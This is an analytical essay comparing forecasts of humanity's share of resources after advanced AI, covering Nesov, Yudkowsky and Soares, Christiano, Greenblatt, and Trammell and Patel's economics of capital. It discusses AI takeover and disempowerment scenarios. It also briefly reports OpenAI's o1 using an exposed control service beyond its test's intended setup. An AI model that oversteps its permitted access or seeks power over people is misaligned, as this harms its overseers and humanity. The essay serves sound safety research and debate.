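Nesov is most uncertain about the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage over humans. He defines artificial general intelligences (AGIs) as AIs that can develop technology indefinitely without essential human input, and he expects the first ones to come before superintelligence. They would think faster than people, copy themselves easily and combine what the copies had learned. But they would face the same alignment problem as humans, because a superintelligence might not share their goals either.

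AGIs might therefore stop anyone from building a superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they knew how to do it safely. If they succeeded, they could align the eventual superintelligence with themselves, and might pass on the slight concern for humanity they had learned from human data. Such a pause would strengthen the first step of Nesov's argument, but it would also give AGIs more time to compete with humans for power.

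Some readers doubt that AGIs would pause. One expected them to accelerate progress instead, because this reader saw no reason for an AI to prefer its present values to those of a wiser successor. Another argued that companies will train AIs mainly to do research, so the AIs might want to continue it at once and treat any longer-term aims as secondary. This second argument appeared in the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a review of an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

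One participant thought a pause was likely but was not reassured by it. In this participant's view, AIs that took over before becoming superintelligent would be less able to control the consequences, even if they wanted to spare people. The participant expected humans to be permanently disempowered at the least, and thought extinction was more likely after such a takeover than after one by a superintelligence with the same values.

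Protecting people could at first require a large sacrifice even from a superintelligence. Nesov points out that its expansion would begin on Earth, where humans live, and that every delay puts more of the universe out of reach. By Ord's figures, a one-day delay would lose about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of the reachable universe, which is 10¹⁷ times the share in the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that wanted as much of the universe as possible would therefore care far more about avoiding a day's delay than about keeping that sunlight.

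The AI might therefore look for a faster way to preserve humanity. Nesov suggests that it could digitise everyone and rebuild them later. An even less generous AI could let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the first generation of people. He accepts that this would kill everyone now alive, but it would preserve the future of humanity as he defines it. His probability of human survival therefore includes outcomes in which no one alive today survives.

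### Nesov's probabilities

Nesov has given two sets of figures, the first in the 2025 discussion of his post and the second in an exchange in early 2026. The second set has no separate figure for the best outcome, so the table shows what remains after subtracting the figures for extinction and disempowerment.

| Outcome | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 15–30% |
| Permanent disempowerment | about 77% (the remainder) | about 63–77% |
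| Humanity gets a significant part of the endowment | 2% | at most about 7–8.5% |
| A future seriously at odds with what people would want on reflection | 1% | no figure given |

The 2026 numbers come from his statement that disempowerment makes up "maybe 90%" of the futures without extinction. The other 10% of those futures is 8.5% of all futures if extinction has a 15% chance, and 7% if it has a 30% chance.

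His estimate of the chance of something better therefore appears to have risen from 2% to as much as 8.5%, but he may not have changed his mind. In his 2025 numbers, disempowerment already made up about 96% of the futures without extinction, and he may have rounded that down to 90% the following year. The numbers are his own judgement, and he has published no model behind them. He considers a large human share unlikely, but his estimates are probably too rough to distinguish 2% from 8%.

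### Stars or server racks

In the 2026 exchange, Nesov proposed distinguishing disempowerment from a good outcome by whether individual humans end up with at least a star each, or the equivalent computing power, for much longer than trillions of years. He contrasted this with a humanity that survives on a few "server racks".

He prefers to judge the result because he thinks AIs could manipulate any test based on how it came about. Highly capable AIs might persuade people to sign unfavourable trade agreements or appoint AIs as their successors. They could also settle distant stars without violating anyone's property rights, because nobody owns those stars today. If humans had agreed to every step, the result would pass a test that ruled out only theft and violence.

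The two ends of the test are extremely far apart. If ten billion people lived as digital minds that each needed 20 watts, as Newberry estimates, they would use 2 × 10¹¹ watts in total, about a millionth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Giving each of them a star like the Sun would take 2 × 10²⁵ times as much power.

Giving ten billion people a star each would take only about 10⁻¹⁰ of the endowment, or a tenth of the stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way. Humanity could therefore pass Nesov's test for individuals and still fall short on his concern about its share of the whole, because AIs could keep practically everything.

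If humanity's descendants multiplied, giving each person a star would require a much larger share of the endowment. But a tiny share could be enough if humans kept their numbers low, and even a large share might not be enough if they used it to create as many people as possible. Reporting the total share and the amount per person separately would be clearer.

Nesov also complains that forecasters often count permanent disempowerment as a good outcome. Someone who expects to live for another fifty years may see little wrong with a world in which people are comfortable while the AI economy grows around them. But the resources they lacked would matter much more if they could live for trillions of years and become superintelligent. A forecast that gives only the chance of survival, or of avoiding takeover, doesn't show whether humanity would keep a server rack or a galaxy.

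### Greenblatt's reply

Nesov raised this complaint with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 40%. Nesov asked how much of the remaining 60% would leave humanity with a significant part of all accessible resources.

Greenblatt replied that he doesn't count every future with human survivors as a success. By takeover he means that AIs gain resources in ways that people would reasonably consider mostly illegitimate. They might do this without violence, for example by capturing governments through plans that citizens would strongly oppose if they understood them. Many people could survive such a takeover and keep some resources, though he doubts that their property rights would last. Greenblatt's 40% therefore already includes some of what Nesov calls disempowerment.

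Greenblatt leaves out cases in which AIs gain nearly everything through trade. For example, people might fail to align AIs well but employ them for wages anyway. If the AIs then formed a cartel to keep their wages high, they could end up with most of the world's resources without a takeover. Greenblatt considers this possible but too unlikely to change his overall forecast. Without a misaligned takeover, he doesn't expect any AIs to disempower humans other than those that humans have appointed as their successors.

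That exception makes his forecast hard to compare with Nesov's. If people deliberately handed the future to AIs they admired, Greenblatt would not count it as a takeover, but Nesov would still ask whether individual humans had stars. Greenblatt didn't estimate how often people would appoint successors, so readers can't infer from his 60% how often he expects humans to keep a large share themselves.

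They also disagree about whether AIs can be sorted into aligned and misaligned. Nesov expects AIs to be about as aligned with humans as humans are with each other, which he calls weak alignment. Such AIs might never do anything Greenblatt would call a takeover, but could still prefer to use the galaxies for their own purposes. In the economist's version of this worry, growth slowly leaves humans behind even if no AI is hostile.

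To defend his forecast, Greenblatt would need to show that, without a takeover, humans would keep enough power over AIs to claim new resources as the economy expanded into space. Nesov would need to show that weakly aligned AIs would end up with nearly all of those resources even if they respected human institutions. He has described how this could happen, but showing that an outcome is possible only weakly supports odds of nine to one.

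### Whether the middle ground is narrow

Another participant in the 2026 exchange thought Nesov's outcome was unstable. AIs would have to care enough about humans not to eliminate them as rivals or kill them as a side effect of industrial growth, but not enough to respect their wishes for long lives or a large part of the universe. The participant called this a knife's edge and expected the future to reliably end in either extinction or utopia.

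They considered utopia fairly likely because human welfare would take so little of the total resources. They also put more weight on people who already exist than on creating happy people in the future. They would not see it as tragic if humans flourished on 10% of the galaxy and AIs used the other 90% for alien purposes.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Taken literally, 10% of the Milky Way is about a ten-billionth of the endowment, so Nesov might call this "utopia" permanent disempowerment. He replied that AIs would not give humanity 10%, or even 1%, just because humans were here first. He seems to have been talking about a share of everything, while the other participant was asking whether people would flourish.

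The rest of the disagreement concerns how an AI's behaviour changes as it cares more about humans. In the saturating case of the allocation model, the human share stays tiny over almost the whole range of concern, so the middle ground is very wide. It is narrow only if more concern soon leads the AI to value human use of distant galaxies as well as human welfare. Defenders of the knife's-edge view would have to show that an AI that values human welfare would also value human use of distant galaxies, while Nesov would have to show that training can produce concern for welfare alone.

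A reader of the 2025 post made a similar objection. The reader argued that humanity would die out, quickly or slowly, if AIs valued humans slightly less than other uses of the same resources, while AIs that valued humans slightly more would share power and take human opinions into account. The reader called the balance between these outcomes very fragile. The reader also thought AIs trained on human writing would probably value humans in the abstract, but was less sure that this would protect particular people.

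The lower limit does seem fragile, because an AI that cares only slightly about humans might not give up even the few resources needed to preserve them. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* objected that humans have often failed to protect indigenous peoples and endangered species. Another replied that people do devote some effort to conservation, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity. Nesov agrees that his argument fails if AI has no concern for humans, and that needing few resources improves humanity's chances only up to a point.

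It is less clear why a little more concern would lead to shared power. People can spend more on a nature reserve without giving its animals any power, and AIs could likewise improve human lives without consulting humans about other galaxies. The reader would be right about this upper limit only if AIs valued human decisions as well as human comfort.

Human survival could also be temporary. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also takes human disempowerment as the baseline, even if developers align AIs with their users, but says humans would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. Nesov's more hopeful forecast requires the AIs to keep a slight concern for humans for as long as the AIs exist.

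Another LessWrong comment suggests checking for wishful thinking by ruling out permanent disempowerment and reassigning its probability to the other outcomes. People who believe that humanity will survive must then argue that AIs would give it a large share, while anyone who doubts that AIs would share must predict extinction. Nesov's 2025 figures would leave about 77 percentage points to reassign.

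## The view that superintelligence would leave humanity nothing

Nesov's forecast that humanity survives with a tiny share depends on AIs caring slightly about humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AIs would, and they expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. Both the human-controlled share and the human-benefiting share would then be zero.

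They describe the aftermath in *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They fear that ten thousand years from now, AI systems will have enclosed every star within ten thousand light-years to harvest its energy, and that nobody will be there to enjoy it. Their best guess is that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness, so an AI would have little reason to preserve consciousness unless it valued it for its own sake. They put the chance that it would well below 50%, and the chance that it would value happy experiences lower still. So they don't expect other minds to flourish in humanity's place, though they admit they are guessing.

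### The sunlight comparison

A common reply is that space is so large that a superintelligence could leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines an AI that builds a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that captures its light. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius R of 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance d of 150 billion metres, so it blocks a disc of area πR² on a sphere of area 4πd². The gap would therefore cost this fraction of the Sun's output:

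R² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky says that asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight is like asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would say no.

Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, and another said that anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's narrower point is that whether Arnault buys a $77 cookie depends on whether he wants one, and hardly at all on his fortune. Even if he spent his money at random, he could make only about 2.2 billion purchases of $77, and there are far more ways to spend $77.

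Another reader thought a better comparison would be a request to keep something we already have, which a billionaire might grant more readily than a request for a gift. But humans might not be the only ones asking, and one participant imagined a superintelligence with a long line of AI predecessors, each with a claim to its own planet.

The comparison counts against the claim Yudkowsky was answering. He points out that eight billion people use about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do it with a small part of one planet's energy, but the size of the Sun or the universe has no bearing on whether it would want to.

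### Why an AI would want Earth's resources too

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would keep gathering energy after it had plenty. He thinks training encourages this kind of persistence, and his example is OpenAI's o1. In a 2024 test, OpenAI asked the model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model searched the network, found a control service that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the text.

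Yudkowsky argues that developers get hard-working AIs because they reward systems for solving hard problems. An easygoing AI would be less profitable, so some company would replace it. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. An AI with a hundred odd goals, he says, would keep seeking energy if just one of them could always use a little more.

One test of one model is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. The test shows persistence at an assigned task, but the argument depends on an AI having open-ended goals of its own. Yudkowsky's point about competition is stronger, because it requires only one AI among many to have such goals.

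Soares gives two further reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which assumes an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. The AI could burn the biosphere for energy as well as harvest the Sun. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived and which survive because some humans like them.

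The threat from a rival could be serious before an AI has secured its position, but after that it seems the weaker of his two reasons. A participant in the discussion pointed out that the AI could then assign several superintelligent guards to every human, using about as many resources as it takes to keep the humans alive.

### What sparing humans would cost

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans, mostly because it could build industry faster. Building as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect. He estimated that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. On Soares's assumptions about how fast AI would develop, he thought the delay would be hours or days.

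Greenblatt reached similar figures in 2025, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would lose them well below a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving the planet would take more, though probably still under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, or uploads, might take about a trillionth.

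We can check these guesses against Ord's figure for the yearly loss, one part in 5.5 billion. The last column below shows the same fraction of Arnault's fortune.

| Delay to expansion | Part of the reachable universe lost | Same part of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 8 cents |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | $2.60 |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $31 |

Christiano's range corresponds to delays of between two days and five and a half years, so his guess of about a month falls well within it. Greenblatt's figures also fit. Giving up the sunlight itself would sacrifice almost nothing by comparison. As a share of the whole endowment instead of one star, it would be like asking Arnault for less than a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

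A month's delay would lose the AI about a quarter of a galaxy, but humans would not receive it because it would be out of everyone's reach. The survivors might live on the sunlight that falls on one planet.

### Whether AIs would care in the right way

Because keeping humans alive would take so few resources, even a very weak preference about humans could decide whether they survive. Christiano thinks such preferences are quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he notes that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He has also argued that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Humans evolved to be this kind without being trained for it, whereas developers train AIs to imitate people and to behave kindly. Humans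 are only one example, but he considers that better evidence than an unsupported guess that kindness is rare.

Yudkowsky agrees that very little concern would be enough, but he said in a Q&A for the podcast Bankless (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*) that making an AI care a tiny amount is basically the same problem as making it care completely. He compared it to building a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally, since programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11.

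That comparison fits an AI whose concern for humans has to be designed, but Christiano suggests that concern might arise without anyone designing it, as it did in people. To answer him, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that concern arising by accident would probably be the wrong kind.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement, attempts this. It warns against treating alignment as a single scale, on which an AI that behaves well 95% of the time must be 95% good. An AI might develop something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, and still keep only a version of humanity that it had altered to suit its preferences. People might do the same to nature if they could, by removing the parasites that cause agony.

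Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", it could satisfy that preference in many different ways. It might grant every wish within a small energy budget until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect reality to be stranger.

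In the allocation model for an uncontrolled AI, w, the weight on humans, could be small, but u, the measure of what humans gain, was assumed to be correct. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would probably have the wrong u, so raising w would only make it devote more resources to a distorted version of what benefits humans.

Christiano has replied that someone who tries to help weaker creatures normally stops if the creatures hate the help. He doesn't think an AI would have to work out people's ideal wishes to avoid murdering them. Soares is less worried about help that people openly reject. He expects people to agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. As an example of helpers imposing their own values, he said that humans who met a young alien species would probably teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

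Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and warp them rather than kill them. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he also said that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future, perhaps on an asteroid turned into a computer or even around a star. He had given these possibilities little thought because he cares far more about losing the rest of the endowment.

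Christiano's argument is the better one against the claim that everyone would almost certainly die. It requires only that some of an AI's many preferences favour the people who already exist, and such an AI could avoid the worst mistakes fairly simply by asking people what they want. The argument gives less reason to expect that the survivors would have good lives, because an AI could respect people's plain refusal to die and still shape their later wishes however it liked.

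### How slight care could fail

Even an AI with the right kind of concern might let people die. A reader of Greenblatt's estimate questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a small percentage of its resources on them. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but prefer gaining an extra galaxy to keeping humans.

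Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000 units. Such an AI would lose more by killing eight billion people than it would gain from the solar system, but less than it would gain from the reachable universe. The commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them.

The conclusion doesn't follow from those numbers. Humanity would be worth eight million stars to this AI. If the reachable universe contains 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, as Ord estimates, the AI would accept a delay of between about 14 seconds and 23 minutes, which is far too short to move eight billion people into shelters.

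Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on people however much it had. He thinks people often behave this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. His case therefore depends on AIs having something like a scruple about killing people who already exist, not just a mild liking for humans.

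Greenblatt also considers impatient AIs. If an AI valued resources 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of everything it valued from a month's delay. That is more than 50 million times the physical loss from the same delay. Impatience would help humans in one way, by giving the AI less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

Competition could give even patient AIs a strong reason not to delay. If several AIs race to expand, a delay of a few days may barely reduce the total resources they capture but greatly change who gets them, so an AI that stopped to protect people could lose most of its share. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of simple indifference. Soares doubted that AIs would fight over resources for long, because he expected a single AI to gain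 a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, competition would account for fewer deaths, and people's survival would depend more on the winning AI's goals.

An AI might also leave humanity nothing through neglect. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work, because even these take attention and planning. He considers this failure plausible but unlikely in an AI running a vast industrial expansion.

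Even if people survived, their lives might not look much like ordinary life. An AI that cared very slightly about humans could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping them alive in shelters.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combined these possibilities to estimate what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. The figures below are his personal judgements, and he called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

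He begins with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else would pay them to. He puts the chance that such a motive would be too weak at about 20%:

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or about 70%

He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of much stronger concern, above one part in a thousand, which would probably overcome most of the obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, and the product rises to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk slightly further. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all cases, it kills about 30% of people.

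An AI might also actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might acquire some strange preference about them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing mass death and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

The takeover itself could also kill people. A weak AI has more reason to kill because it can't otherwise be sure of winning. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs might also cause deaths. But an AI might need human allies for a while. Greenblatt expects that, if expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

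He puts the total risk of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die from all causes. That adds 26 percentage points, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. The commenter who gave the example about stars accepted much of Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that the AI would have any motive to spare people at no more than 10–15%. Only about 1 percentage point of that was for preferences acquired in training, because the commenter thought developers who could make an AI genuinely care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover. Most of the rest was for possible dealings with aliens.

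A simplified version of Greenblatt's calculation shows what the lower figure does. Let c be the chance that the AIs have some motive to keep people alive. As an illustration, assume that expansion kills everyone if they have none and never kills everyone if they have one. Then add Greenblatt's 4% and 5% as independent risks:

chance of extinction = 1 − c × 0.96 × 0.95

| Chance of any motive to spare humans (c) | Chance of extinction after takeover |
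|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% |
| 50% (assumed) | 54% |
| 15% (commenter's upper figure) | 86% |
| 10% (commenter's lower figure) | 91% |

The first row is close to Greenblatt's own 25%, so the shortcut changes the result little. Changing only his opening judgement moves the forecast most of the way to Yudkowsky and Soares's. Without payment by others, Greenblatt's forecast might be roughly that of the 50% row, since he said in the discussion that he gave about even odds to AIs being kind enough to want humans alive. He thought such payment was the more important source of protection.

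Part of the remaining gap comes from how people define death and extinction. Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as death if the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and he counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. Soares counts replacing people with an improved imitation as killing them, and he thinks most people would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran copies of their brains. He and Greenblatt could therefore predict the same events and still report different chances of extinction.

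## The view that humans keep most resources if AI stays under control

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody could control a superintelligence. If people can control it, it is a kind of property, and whatever it produces belongs to its owners. Humans as a group would then keep nearly the whole cosmic endowment, and the main uncertainty would be which humans got it.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel consider how wealth would be divided in such a world. In a note introducing the essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies. The essay itself deals with income and wealth, so extending its conclusions to control of galaxies requires further assumptions.

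### Why capital has not already taken everything

Capital means everything productive apart from labour, such as tools, factories and computers. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow across generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and wages rise. In rich countries, capital's share of income has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

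The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In the usual simple model, with technology held fixed, the ratio of capital income to wages changes in proportion to:

(capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Extra capital raises capital's share if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one, because the exponent is then negative. The table illustrates this with an assumed starting share of 40%.

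| Capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 times as much | 0.7% | 40% | 87% |
| 1 million times as much | under 0.0001% | 40% | 99.8% |

In practice, capital's share did not collapse as machines multiplied, because inventions also made each worker more productive. Trammell and Patel take this as further evidence that labour has been scarce, since inventors would have focused on saving capital if capital had been the bottleneck. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. If adding machines had stayed useful without adding workers, economic growth should have kept accelerating, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

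### When machines can do all the work

If robots and AI could do every job, owners could keep adding machines without running short of people to operate them, so the return on each machine would no longer fall as their number grew. Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share of income would approach 100%. Wages might still be very high by today's standards, but they would make up a shrinking share of total income.

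Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach the same limit with a different model. In it, physical machines need instructions, which can come from human minds or from AI, and machines and instructions are always complements. Once AI can supply all the instructions, hardware becomes the scarce input and earns nearly all the income. The owners of AI software may do extremely well at first, but their share of income then falls towards zero because software is easy to copy.

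Hardware's share can reach one only if the supply of instructions keeps growing faster than the supply of hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Under that assumption, their formula generally puts hardware's long-run share below one.

There is little sign yet that AI is shifting income away from workers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that labour's share of American income had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since records began in 1947. But Gregory Daco, an economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told the magazine that the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom.

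*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a 2026 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares three stylised forecasts. If AI is a modest technology, labour's share is 56.6% and workers need a transfer of 2.7% of national income. If AI creates many new tasks for people, labour's share is 51.4% and workers need no transfer. In the most dramatic forecast, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income, but labour still keeps a 22.9% share.

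### Whether capital's share would really reach one

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that a rise in capital's share from 30% to 70% would transform society but still leave workers with a substantial income. He sees only two ways for labour's share to reach zero. Machines could be perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task in which humans had even a comparative advantage, or capital could keep growing faster than labour without limit.

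The second route requires people to keep investing however many machines already exist. They will do so only if the income from one more machine covers its loss of value and also rewards them for waiting:

return on the next machine > depreciation + reward for waiting

Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at about 3% a year. He thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it. The return would then have to stay above 33% a year forever, or accumulation would stop and labour would keep some share of income.

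The 33% hurdle is probably too high for the long run. Hardware becomes obsolete because newer hardware does the same work for less money. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, then after ten years the same money buys about 35 times as much, so each unit of computing has to earn far less to repay an investor. If progress stops, hardware loses value only through physical wear, which Albrecht suggests might be 5% a year. Rapid obsolescence could slow capital accumulation but seems unlikely to halt it permanently.

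The amount of matter within reach sets a firmer limit. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel expect this share to rise towards 100% as technology matures and machines fill the available space. Most income would then go to whoever owned the land, energy and stars.

Albrecht's argument matters a great deal for people who live on wages, but much less for the human share as a whole, because wages, profits and rents all go to humans as long as humans own the machines and the land.

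### Which humans would own the galaxies

Wealth is already far more concentrated than income. Economists measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| What is divided | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
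| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public company shares | over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation, if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return | perhaps 0.95 |

If all wealth became equally productive, the American income figure would rise to about 0.75, the figure for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher because poorer people hold much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Even fewer people own shares in start-ups, which may gain the most from AI. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, so small investors cannot buy into a growing part of the economy.

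Suppose ten billion people divided 20 billion galaxies in the same proportions as American households own stock. An equal division would instead give each person two galaxies.

| Group, by wealth | Part of US household shares | Galaxies per person (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 108 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 8.7 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.3 |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.04 |

On average, a person in the poorest half would own a twenty-fifth of a galaxy, or about four billion stars if the galaxy resembled the Milky Way. That would be more than enough for a comfortable life, but many people in this group would own nothing because they have no shares today.

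Trammell and Patel expect the division to change over time because small differences in saving compound. Suppose everyone earns a 20% annual return on their wealth. One family reinvests 90% of its income and another reinvests half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. If the first family starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it has about 92% after a century. Before full automation, its saving would have lowered returns and raised wages for everyone else, but this no longer happens once the economy is fully automated.

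Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. The Kelly rule is an investment formula that maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. For example, suppose someone can repeatedly bet on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time, doubling their stake on heads and losing it on tails. If they bet 20% of their money each time, a typical fortune grows by about 2% per bet. If they bet 5%, it grows by only 0.9%, and if they bet 50%, it shrinks by about 3%. Trammell and Patel say that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors close to the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with nearly everything, given enough time.

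They conclude that the world would go to people who start rich, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind their heirs to do the same. Today's fortunes often disappear when an heir spends them or a new entrepreneur overtakes the family business. With AI running the businesses, there would be few new entrepreneurs, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working.

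Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by importing machines that make their cheap labour more productive, but this would no longer help if labour had little value.

### Claims that would have to last forever

Trammell and Patel state some of the conditions their forecast depends on, including a stable world and no strong redistribution. It also depends on humans remaining the main owners of capital and understanding enough to direct AI advisers far more capable than themselves. Above all, it depends on everyone forever honouring property claims of any size.

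People might not respect those claims even if AIs did, so today's shareholdings are a poor guide to who would own the galaxies. If democracy survives, most voters will own almost nothing of an immensely rich economy and will have an obvious reason to vote for a larger share. If it doesn't, the people who command the AI systems and robotic armies will have little need to respect shareholders' claims.

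Someone who owns shares in an AI company has a claim on its machines, but that claim extends to a galaxy only if the law lets companies keep whatever their machines reach first, and no such law exists. A government or an international agreement could instead divide the galaxies equally before anyone sets out. Patel's line about galaxies is therefore safer to read as a description of what would happen if nobody changed the rules.

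Trammell and Patel think people could keep enough political power to change them. People can get power from being able to cause destruction as well as from being needed for production, and AI might spread that destructive ability widely. Trammell and Patel hope for an arrangement that gives ordinary people enough destructive power to demand a say without letting them wreck the world.

A reader of Trammell and Patel replied that biological weapons mostly threaten people, and would threaten a state less as it came to rely on machines. The reader added that a state would regard a large population with such weapons as a danger to contain. This seems right, since the threat would give rulers a reason to watch people more closely as well as to share with them. Elections, courts and human control of the armed forces look like more promising safeguards, if people secure them before their labour loses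 its value.

### Taxes on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is the one Piketty proposed, a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated around the world. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, because people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. But if people lived for thousands of years, there would be few inheritances to tax.

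If a flat tax on all income funds an equal grant to everyone, and nobody changes their behaviour, the Gini coefficient falls by the same percentage as the tax rate. A tax of about 56% would therefore lower the Gini coefficient for income from 0.95 to the American figure of 0.42. This leaves out any wealth that owners hide, move or choose not to accumulate.

Owners could easily move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% annual return, it takes roughly a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. The low-tax country could soon outgrow all the others, which would then be too weak to punish it. Trammell and Patel add that owners might put their machines in international waters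 or outer space, where no country can tax them.

Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Firms then pay more for capital and have less left for wages. If firms just break even, the two changes must balance:

capital's share × rise in the cost of capital = labour's share × fall in wages

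Each 1% rise in the cost of capital lowers wages by about 0.7% when capital's share is 40%, and by 4% when it is 80%. In this model, giving the tax revenue to workers does not leave them better off. A small tax raises only as much as they lose in wages, and a larger one raises less than they lose.

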